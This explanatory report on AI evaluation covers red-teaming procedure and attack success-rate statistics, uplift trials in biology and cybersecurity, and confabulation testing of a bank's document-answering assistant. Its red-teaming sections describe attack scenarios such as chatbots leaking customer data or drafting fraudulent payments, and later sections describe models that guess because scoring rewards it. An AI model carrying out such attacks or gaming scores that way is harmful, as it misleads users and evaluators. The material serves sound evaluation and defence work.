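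- **Two laboratories, one model.** Give both the same benchmark and the same written protocol, and see how far apart their scores are. Without this, nobody knows how much of the difference between two published scores comes from the testers.
- **Grader accuracy by model and language.** A grader that is 97% specific on one model's replies may be 93% specific on another's, and that alone could reverse a ranking.
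- **Test-like against realistic prompts.** Send a model the same requests in both forms and compare the violation rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3%, a tester needs about 3,800 prompts of each kind.
- **Cheaper tests.** The Network leaves open whether a less expensive version of a test can count as good practice, and which steps a tester with little money should put first. Somebody could run the full procedure and several reduced ones on the same models and see which savings change the conclusions.

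## Red teaming

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, whereas the people or programs in a red team can use each reply to decide what to try next. Red teams can therefore find failures that nobody had thought to test for, but their results are much harder to compare because two teams rarely look for the same things with the same effort.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where such a team modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. The computer security field later adopted the practice, and AI companies borrowed it from computer security.

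### Planning the exercise

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is one of the more detailed public procedures for red teaming. It covers systems built on large language models and has 15 steps, from deciding to set up a team to checking that the fixes worked. The institute, a government body, revised the guide in March 2025 after a trial on a system that looks up documents before it answers.

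The bank first has to decide what to test. The institute recommends testing the whole application, because a secure model from an outside supplier doesn't make the software around it secure. Microsoft's red team also tests whole applications. Its 2025 paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describes red teaming as a way to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete systems. Many questions about how to run an exercise remain open, according to the paper.

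The team next writes a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. The bank might worry about a customer who wants to see somebody else's balance, and about a stranger who can only write in the reference field of a payment. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the team write a risk scenario (what could go wrong and what damage it would do) and then one or more attack scenarios (where the attacker gets in and which defences stand in the way). The scenarios have to cover seven concerns: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The team can't try everything, so it picks the most likely or most damaging scenarios.

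The team also decides how much the testers know. A tester with no inside information is closest to an outside attacker, while one who has the design documents can check more of the defences. If the bank rents its model, the supplier's terms may rule out inside access and limit the number of queries. Attacks on the live service could disrupt it for customers, but a separate copy may behave differently. Before testing starts, the bank and the team agree on when to halt the exercise and whom to call about an urgent flaw.

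The institute wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the managers who build the system and to have help from experts in the field. For the bank, those experts might be a fraud investigator and a lawyer who knows the lending rules. The choice of testers affects what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months before release. A report of no failures in a difficult area may only mean that nobody had time to test it.

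### Running the attacks

Automated tools can run a large set of known attacks quickly and repeat them exactly, but they produce many false positives and can't go beyond that set. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore uses them for a first pass. Experts then check the apparent successes by hand, adapt them to the system, and run them against the whole application to see whether any harm follows. For example, if a bank's chatbot writes a fraudulent payment order, that is a problem even if the payment system rejects it, but a smaller one than if the money leaves the bank. AI agents can write their own attacks when given a goal, and they sometimes find routes that experts missed, but directing them takes skill.

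The same input can get different replies, so before it begins, the team needs a rule for counting failures and a fixed number of repeats. The bank could count any reply that contains another customer's data as a failure, and try each attack 20 times. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The team should keep every input and reply, because the people who repair the system will need them.

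### Severity, repair and retest

The red team's report records the conditions and route of each successful attack, why it counts as a success, and whether the bank's staff noticed it. The managers responsible for the system then write a final report, which rates the findings by likelihood and damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute provides no severity scale, so each organisation has to make its own.

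One weakness of this arrangement is that the people who rate the flaws are the people who would have to delay the product to fix them. Another is that the institute's worked example counts damage mainly in lost sales, bad publicity, a falling share price and lawsuits from shareholders. If the chatbot shows one customer's transactions to an abusive former partner, the bank may lose almost nothing, even if the customer is harmed. The institute also asks managers to consider privacy and the other safety concerns, but a bank would do better to score harm to customers separately and let the red team propose that score.

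Repairs can come in stages, with a quick fix first and a lasting one later. Then somebody has to test again, and a few clean tries prove very little. By the 3/n shortcut for clean runs, an attack that worked 5% of the time before the repair needs about 60 clean tries before the bank can be confident that the repair did anything. The retest should include new wordings as well, since a filter may have learned only the old one. (Under the institute's procedure the red team disbands once management approves the repair plan, which comes before the retest. Whoever does the retest may have only the logs to go on.)

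### What an attack success rate counts

Teams often sum up an exercise in an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates give the share of goals the attacker reached, not, as the name suggests, the share of attempts that worked. A goal is usually one harmful request. Some researchers allow one attempt per goal, while others allow hundreds and count the goal as reached if any of them works.

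If each of K attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, the same system gives very different results:

| Attempts per goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real case. The inventors of one attack method reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. They took 392 replies per goal for their own method but only one for the older method, so we can't conclude from these rates that the new method is better, though it may well be. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

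They also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each in one configuration, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best one scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who reports a new attack's success rate over many tries should at least show that it is higher than the rate from repeating the plain request.

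### When attempts are not independent

The 63% in the table depends on the attempts being independent. If a tester knows only that each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success could be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the attempts all succeed or fail together, and 100% if every set of 100 attempts contains exactly one success.

Near-copies of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the success rate over many attempts. Differences between goals also lower it. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the team will have reached only 43% of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they changed a model's settings. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% in most settings, but the rate after 49 attempts varied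 a good deal and was higher where more of the goals had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

A tester who learns from each reply is more likely to succeed at least once. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.8%. The bank can reduce the overall chance by limiting attempts. An attacker who loses the account after five attempts, and can't open another, has about a 5% chance of succeeding if each attempt has a constant 1% chance.

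A single success rate is therefore a poor summary. A team that logs every attempt can report the share of goals reached after one, ten and 100 attempts, along with the results for each goal, so that readers can compare tests at the same number of attempts and on the same goals.

### Why two results seldom compare

Red-teaming results may not be comparable, even with equal numbers of attempts, if the goals differ. The 160 requests labelled "harmful" in the study of 17 methods included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests in the political activities category and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not, so a model that answers most of them may still be safe.

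The judging also has to be comparable across systems, and using the same judge does not guarantee this. In one example, two systems that both fail half the time get measured failure rates of 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

Before the bank compares two suppliers' attack success rates, it should ask for the list of goals, the number of attempts per goal, the rule for success, and the judge's error rates on each system. It may not get this information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Correcting this afterwards usually requires very detailed logs.

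Their argument applies to rates, not to the simpler use of red teaming to find individual flaws. If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance, the bank has a flaw to fix, whatever the rate.

### What has improved since 2024

Feffer and colleagues surveyed red teaming shortly after a US executive order mentioned it eight times without settling who should do it or what should happen as a result. They looked at six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what the term covered. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision to hold back the model, only three resulted in published examples, and none fully reported its cost. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming useful but concluded that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

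They also wrote a list of questions for future teams to answer. The Japanese guide deals with many of them:

| Question from 2024 | Answer from the Japan AI Safety Institute | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| What is the team testing? | The whole system, with a map of its parts and defences | How to describe it so that others can repeat the test |
| What counts as success? | A rule and a number of repeats, fixed in advance | Which rule and what number |
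| Who is on the team? | Independent attack planners and experts in the field | How to tell whether they are good enough |
| What resources do they have? | A budget and schedule for each exercise | Any minimum |
| Who fixes the flaws? | Named managers, with a plan that senior management approves | What level of risk should stop a release |
| Who sees the results? | People inside the organisation, under strict security | What the public or a buyer should see |

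The guide gives conscientious organisations a sequence of steps to follow, which was largely missing before, but it isn't evidence that organisations follow them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), published a few months later, argues that most exercises still concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect lessons already learned in computer security.

### The planned international document

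ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification for red teaming, TS 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. According to its scope, it will apply to all types of AI and cover terminology, risks and attack routes, how to plan and run an exercise, reporting, and when in a system's life to do red teaming. Another planned part of the series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, will build on it.

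The committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. It was still an approved work item in August 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Projects usually take 18 to 36 months, which would put publication between October 2026 and April 2028. Until then, a supplier's claim to comply with 42119-7 cannot be based on a published text.

The project belongs to a joint group of the AI committee and ISO and IEC's software engineering committee, and it draws on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international series on software testing. That series describes how to plan a test, design the cases, prepare the environment, run the test and report incidents, and what the documents should contain. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) already applies the series to AI systems in general, using each system's risks to choose the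 tests. Part 7 will align its methods with the 29119 processes "as appropriate".

The plans, logs and incident reports used in conventional software testing carry over easily to red teaming. Scripted tests do not, because their steps and expected results are written beforehand, whereas a red teamer invents the next attempt after reading the last reply. The 29119 series does allow for unscripted testing, so the committee has something to build on. The most useful outcome would be a standard record of each exercise that doesn't prescribe how the team searches. A bank could then at least see that one supplier's team made ten attempts per goal and another's made 500.

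The Japanese guide covers similar ground in more detail, but for a narrower class of systems. It has worked scenarios and a finished example, and one institute can revise it without waiting for an international vote. The ISO/IEC document would have wider agreement behind it. But its stated scope is "guidance" and "recommendations", so even the finished text may leave each team to choose its own number of attempts and rule for success.

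### Skill, effort, stopping and disclosure

No published standard sets a minimum skill level for red teams. One way to measure a team's skill is to plant known weaknesses in copies of a system and record what share the team finds. Crowdworkers, specialists and AI agents could all have the same number of hours. The experiment should also include a crowd with plenty of time and open-ended instructions, because Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that had tried this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an accreditation programme for outside auditors of AI companies, and accreditors could use a test like this to measure auditors' red-teaming skill.

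The most informative experiment on red-teaming effort is to have several independent teams test the same unchanged system, with the same goals, hours and counting rule. If their results differ widely, a single team's result depends as much on the team as on the system. The overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many flaws they missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is 15/0.3, or 50. The two teams found 29 of them and missed 21. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws.

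A team could use a similar calculation to decide when to stop. It would divide the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of successful attacks. With ten such flaws in 200 successes, the next success has roughly a 5% chance of revealing a new flaw. This calculation, called the Good–Turing estimate, assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way, so it doesn't apply when the team takes up a new approach. Researchers could check the estimate by letting teams continue past the stopping point and counting the new flaws they find.

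Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information, usually through private contracts. They propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and public summaries that leave out sensitive details. Researchers could test how much a summary can leave out by giving one new team the full report of an exercise and another only the public summary. Both teams would try to repeat the exercise on the same system, and researchers would check whether the second team gets close to the rate found in the original exercise.

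## Studies of what people can do with a model's help

An uplift study tests whether access to a model lets a person do something harmful that they could not do with a search engine. Researchers give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. A benchmark can show that a model contains dangerous knowledge, and a red team can show how to get it out, but neither can show whether access to the model makes this difference. The International Network leaves uplift studies out of its benchmark guide, but notes there that they measure a user's ability against a "status quo".

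### How a trial works

The strongest design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people whose skills resemble those of the attacker they worry about, and randomly assign them to two groups so that talent and motivation even out on average. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups get the same amount of time to attempt a safe task that requires some of the same skills as the harmful one. The people who score the results don't know who had the model. Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it.

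Random assignment can produce uneven groups in a small study. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of 40 people in penetration testing, the authorised search for ways into a computer network. Participants were paired by experience, and one person in each pair was randomly chosen to receive a model. Each person had eight hours on an identical copy of the network.

Choosing the right comparison group is difficult. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Some of the studies allowed the comparison group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. A ten-point uplift over a search engine is a very different finding from the same uplift over an expert. Search engines now include AI summaries, so a comparison group with no AI is becoming artificial.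 But if researchers compare each new model only with the previous one, five models that each add three points will together add 15 points without any single study looking alarming.

Cheating is also easier than in a drug trial, because anyone in the comparison group can open a chatbot at home. Researchers can block the websites, and some offer an amnesty afterwards to encourage people to admit what they used. Researchers can't hide from participants which group they are in, so part of any effect may come from what people expect the model to do.

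### How many people it takes

Let p₁ be the success rate of the n₁ people with the model, and p₀ that of the n₀ people without it. The estimated uplift and its 95% confidence interval are

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

If 40 of 200 people succeed with the model and 20 of 200 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points. The trial has found an effect, but it could be small or large.

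To plan a trial, researchers choose the smallest rise they want to detect and the power, which is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if the rise is real. For 80% power, the number of people in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

A rise from 10% to 20% gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group. The number grows quickly as the rise shrinks:

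| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

A study of 30 people, 15 in each group, can therefore detect only very large effects. If two people succeed in each group, the estimated uplift is zero, and the interval runs from about −24 to +24 points. The formula is rough with so few successes, so an exact method would be better. A 30-point rise is then unlikely, but the model could still have more than doubled the success rate. Reporting this result as "no uplift" would be a serious mistake. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

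### What recent trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The model group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

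Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). By the formula above, the uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to +6. The published ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

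The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers expected about 19% of participants to succeed without a model and 40% with one. Only 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of participants succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but attendance came after random assignment, so that comparison is less trustworthy. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the main result, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement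 on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on watching someone do it.

The gain was much clearer on biology questions that people answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline effect of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, seems to be a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), since the ratio of accuracies would be about 3.4. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Although the group of ten answered many questions, it is too small for their results to be strong evidence about novices in general.

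The findings of the two biology studies are compatible. Models may help a good deal with knowledge and much less with laboratory technique, though the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants, representing attackers below expert level, who attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. As in the laboratory, it is hard to measure what the model adds on a task that nearly everybody fails.

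### Guidance from NIST and RAND

NIST's draft on uplift has the number SP 2400-801. NIST published it on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) appeared 18 months earlier. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) It covers benchmarks and uplift studies together, whereas NIST has a separate draft for benchmarks. The suggestions are grouped into four stages, which are design, implementation, execution and documentation. They are meant to ensure that the model caused the difference (internal validity), that the result holds for other people and settings (external validity), and that others can repeat the work. The intended readers include companies that the EU's AI Act requires to evaluate their most capable models. RAND's document offers expert suggestions and NIST's draft is on its way to becoming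 a government publication, but both are voluntary.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a third framework in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They start from four kinds of validity that social scientists use and add a principle on transparency and repeatability. They also note that RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic define uplift differently.

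Commenters on NIST's draft could check whether it defines uplift and specifies what the comparison group may use, how much practice people get with the model, and how small an increase the trial must be able to detect. Trials now differ most on these points.

### Objections and replies

Success at a stand-in task may not predict real harm. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a participant who passed every task had not shown that they could do the whole job. A trial also tests only one route to a harm. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

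The best reply is to test the stand-in task on people who already have the relevant skill. If they do no better than novices, the task does not measure that skill. Researchers can also ask outside experts before the trial what each possible result would mean, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

Models also change faster than trials can finish. After RAND's cyber trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The trial had ended in January 2026, and by June its finding was a poor guide to what a novice could do. The challenges were practice exercises rather than attacks on a real company's defended network, but people using 2025 models had failed to solve them.

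This is a strong objection to using an old trial as reassurance, and it applies equally to the laboratory result, which concerns models from mid-2025. It is a weaker objection to running trials at all, because researchers can reuse the tasks with newer models. Rerunning an agent on the tasks costs little, and a sudden jump in its score can be a sign that a new trial is due. This doesn't work for laboratory tasks, which people still have to do by hand. Models can also change during a trial. One interviewee saw the same model start to refuse more requests after an update, which developers could prevent by giving researchers a frozen version for the length of the study. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the model group gained access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left.

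Experts are a threat as well as novices, and the same model may help them more because a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that groups are also a concern, and that a representative set of participants is probably impossible to recruit. Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, and the students who stand in for them have different motives.

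Researchers can recruit participants at several skill levels, but this is expensive. Suppose a model raises the success rate of novices from 10% to 20% and that of trained people from 30% to 50%. To show with 80% power that the gain is larger for trained people, a trial needs about 560 people in each of four groups. It is cheaper to run separate trials for the types of attacker that matter most and compare the results only roughly.

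Publishing a study in full may be hazardous, because a detailed account of where novices failed would help later ones. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Yet some of what companies leave out is harmless. One interviewee complained that readers of developers' reports can't learn basic facts: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" A developer can publish the hours allowed, group sizes, model versions, success rates and uncertainty intervals, and show the task details only to vetted reviewers. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, and a board without funders would be more convincing.

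### What further trials have to establish

To provide reassurance, a trial has to show that any uplift is small, which is harder than failing to detect it. Researchers would set the largest tolerable rise in the success rate in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If 7% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 410 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points. Such a trial would be more than five times the size of Hong and colleagues', in which each person took part for up to eight weeks. Several laboratories could share the work if they used the same tasks, the same fixed version of the model and the same rules for the comparison group. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a shared library of tasks, which would make this easier.

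Researchers also need to find out whether progress through the early steps leads to success later. The model group in the laboratory trial got further but did not finish more often, and eight weeks may have been too short. A longer trial, with easier versions of the tasks and pilot runs large enough to estimate the baseline success rate, could show whether the models had helped people towards finishing or had only brought them sooner to the step where they got stuck.

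Trials on computer tasks now need three groups instead of two: people alone, people with an agent, and the agent with almost no human direction. If the agent does as well by itself as with a trained user, the user's skill is no longer much of a barrier, and results will be nearly the same whether a study recruits only experts or only novices.

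## Testing complete applications for fabricated answers

The bank also has an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, expenses and benefits from the bank's policy documents. The main risk is confabulation, since few employees will attack the assistant or try to learn anything dangerous from it. For example, an answer may include a leave entitlement that isn't in any policy, and an employee may plan a year around it.

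### Why a good model score does not carry over

A model's score on a public test of factual knowledge is as poor a guide to the bank's leave policy as to its overdraft fees. The assistant also adds parts that no model test covers. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program, the retriever, finds passages in the documents that look relevant, and the model writes an answer from them while following standing instructions from the bank. Each part can go wrong:

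- The document collection may hold two versions of the leave policy, one of them out of date.
- The retriever may find the policy for contractors instead.
- The instructions may push the model to be helpful when the passages don't settle the question.
- The model may misread the right passage.
- The employee may forget to mention having joined four months ago.

Small failure rates at each step of an application add up. Suppose the right policy is up to date 97% of the time, the retriever finds it 90% of the time, and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, the assistant is right about 83% of the time. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singapore trial of application testing, makes the same argument about the extra points of failure that company data and systems introduce.

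Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a new model version, an edited instruction or an updated document can alter an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code. Like a benchmark grade, a test result applies only to the configuration tested, which here includes the documents.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

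An employee asks how much paid parental leave the bank offers and how to apply. The retriever finds the 2024 policy, which gives 16 weeks to anyone with a year's service and asks for eight weeks' notice. The assistant's reply contains four claims. A tester can check each one against the retrieved text and, separately, against the rules now in force:

| Claim in the reply | Against the retrieved text | Against the rules in force |
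|---|---|---|
| Paid leave is 16 weeks | Supported | False: the bank raised it to 20 |
| You need a year's service | Supported | True |
| You must give four weeks' notice | Contradicted | False: it is eight |
| You can split the leave into two blocks | Unsupported | True: it is in a guide for managers |

The reply is 50% supported, 25% unsupported and 25% contradicted. The supported share measures the reply's agreement with its source, which is called faithfulness or grounding. The reply is also 50% true, but the two scores count different claims. The 16 weeks counts as supported but not as true, because the assistant reported it faithfully from a policy that the bank should have removed. The assistant got the two blocks right without any evidence from the source, so that claim counts only towards the true share.

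Checking faithfulness and truth separately shows the bank what to repair. If a claim agrees with the source documents but is false, the bank needs better documents. If the documents contradict the claim, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions. A true claim that the documents don't support is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it, but the model's next guess may be wrong.

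The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing accuracy where the tester has an expected answer and grounding where there is none. Its example is a human resources chatbot whose policies may change regularly. The bank should run both tests on its most important questions, since a grounding test alone would pass an assistant that faithfully quotes withdrawn policies.

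A tester who has an expected answer can also measure completeness, which is the share of its claims that the reply states correctly. If the expected answer has five claims (20 weeks, a year's service, eight weeks' notice, two blocks and the name of the form), this reply scores two out of five.

Counting supported claims can give misleading results. A program that splits sentences carelessly can reduce "You get 16 weeks if you have a year's service" to "you get 16 weeks", which is wrong for a new employee. Padding also raises the score. Ten trivial supported claims would lift the example from 50% to 86%. Even when most claims are supported, many answers can still contain an error. If 97% of claims are supported and each answer has five, about 14% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming the errors are independent.

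*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) deals with padding by setting a stricter rule for an assistant much like the bank's. Every statement about eligibility must be supported by an approved policy and include a citation that the reader can follow, so adding harmless sentences can't make up for an invented entitlement.

Testers need to count refusals separately, because an assistant that refuses every question never makes an unsupported claim. They need some questions that the documents answer, to catch wrong refusals, and some that the documents don't answer, which the assistant should refuse. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, builds questions from a document collection and then removes the relevant information to see whether the model still answers. The hardest questions to refuse correctly are those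 close to the assistant's job. For example, an assistant that handles leave questions should decline to answer "How much leave does my colleague have left?"

### Automatic checkers and human judges

A test with several hundred answers produces thousands of claims, so testers usually have a language model split the answers into claims and check each one. How well these checkers agree with careful labels depends heavily on the task. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, labelled a sample of replies to trivia questions without knowing which model wrote them, with a Claude model as second rater. Ferrer et al. (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested graders on three collections of students' short answers.

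| Checker | Task | Agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Trivia replies: right, wrong or abstained | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The same | 95.4% |
| Program that matches text to accepted answers | The same | 83.8% |
| Four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters | Students' short answers | 72–79% |

The larger models did worse, probably because their task was harder. A trivia answer is usually a name or a date, while a student's explanation can be half right. Policy claims include both kinds. Any decent checker should detect that "four weeks" contradicts "eight weeks", but it is much harder to decide whether a policy that leaves the matter to managers supports the claim "you can usually work from home on Fridays".

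Reviewing only the grades that the checker was unsure of could miss errors. In Ferrer et al.'s tests, a correct grade had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one only 53–69% of the time, where 50% is chance. One model's confidence scores were nearly all between 0.7 and 0.9. The bank should also have people check a random sample, with two human resources specialists labelling the same claims. If the specialists agree with each other on only 90% of claims, the policy wording may be as much at fault as the checker.

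Purpose-built scorers can do better. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes one that rejected 82.1% of wrong answers and accepted 76.1% of right ones. Its reported precision of 95% implies that roughly 82% of all the answers were right. Out of 1,000 answers, it would therefore let through about 624 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so about 5% of the answers staff see would be wrong, down from 18%. But it would also send the help desk about 196 questions that the assistant had answered correctly.

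### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Suppose two versions of the assistant take the same 100-question test. Version A answers everything and gets 80 right. Version B refuses 30 questions and gets 67 of the other 70 right. Version A has the higher accuracy, 80% against 67%, even though it gave 20 wrong answers and Version B gave three.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring helps confabulation persist. If "I don't know" scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth could give partial credit. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

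Kalai and colleagues also trace the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. The model can't infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. The bank's leave policy is probably not in the data at all, so without the right passage the model has little to go on beyond what other employers offer. Retrieval helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

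Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, then L has to be t/(1 − t). The two versions of the assistant would score as follows:

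| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 40 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The later version in *Nature* has 3.)

A company can work out t from its costs. Suppose a refusal sends the employee to the help desk, which costs the bank $5, and a typical wrong answer costs $45 to put right. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × 45 is less than 5, so t is 1 − 5/45, or about 0.89. A wrong answer about parental leave does far more damage, so t should be higher for those questions.

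### Objections and later tests

A penalty for wrong answers gives the model an incentive to abstain, but no information about how likely its answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as t rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard looked harmful because the models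 gave fewer right answers. With the rule stated, it improved every model's score at every penalty.

Moon's results are much less encouraging, though they come from small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and not the number. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, whether they abstained depended very little on how it compared with the threshold. An increase in refusals after adding a penalty therefore doesn't show that the assistant is taking its confidence into account. Testers should check whether refusals rise with t and whether they occur on the questions the assistant would have got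 wrong.

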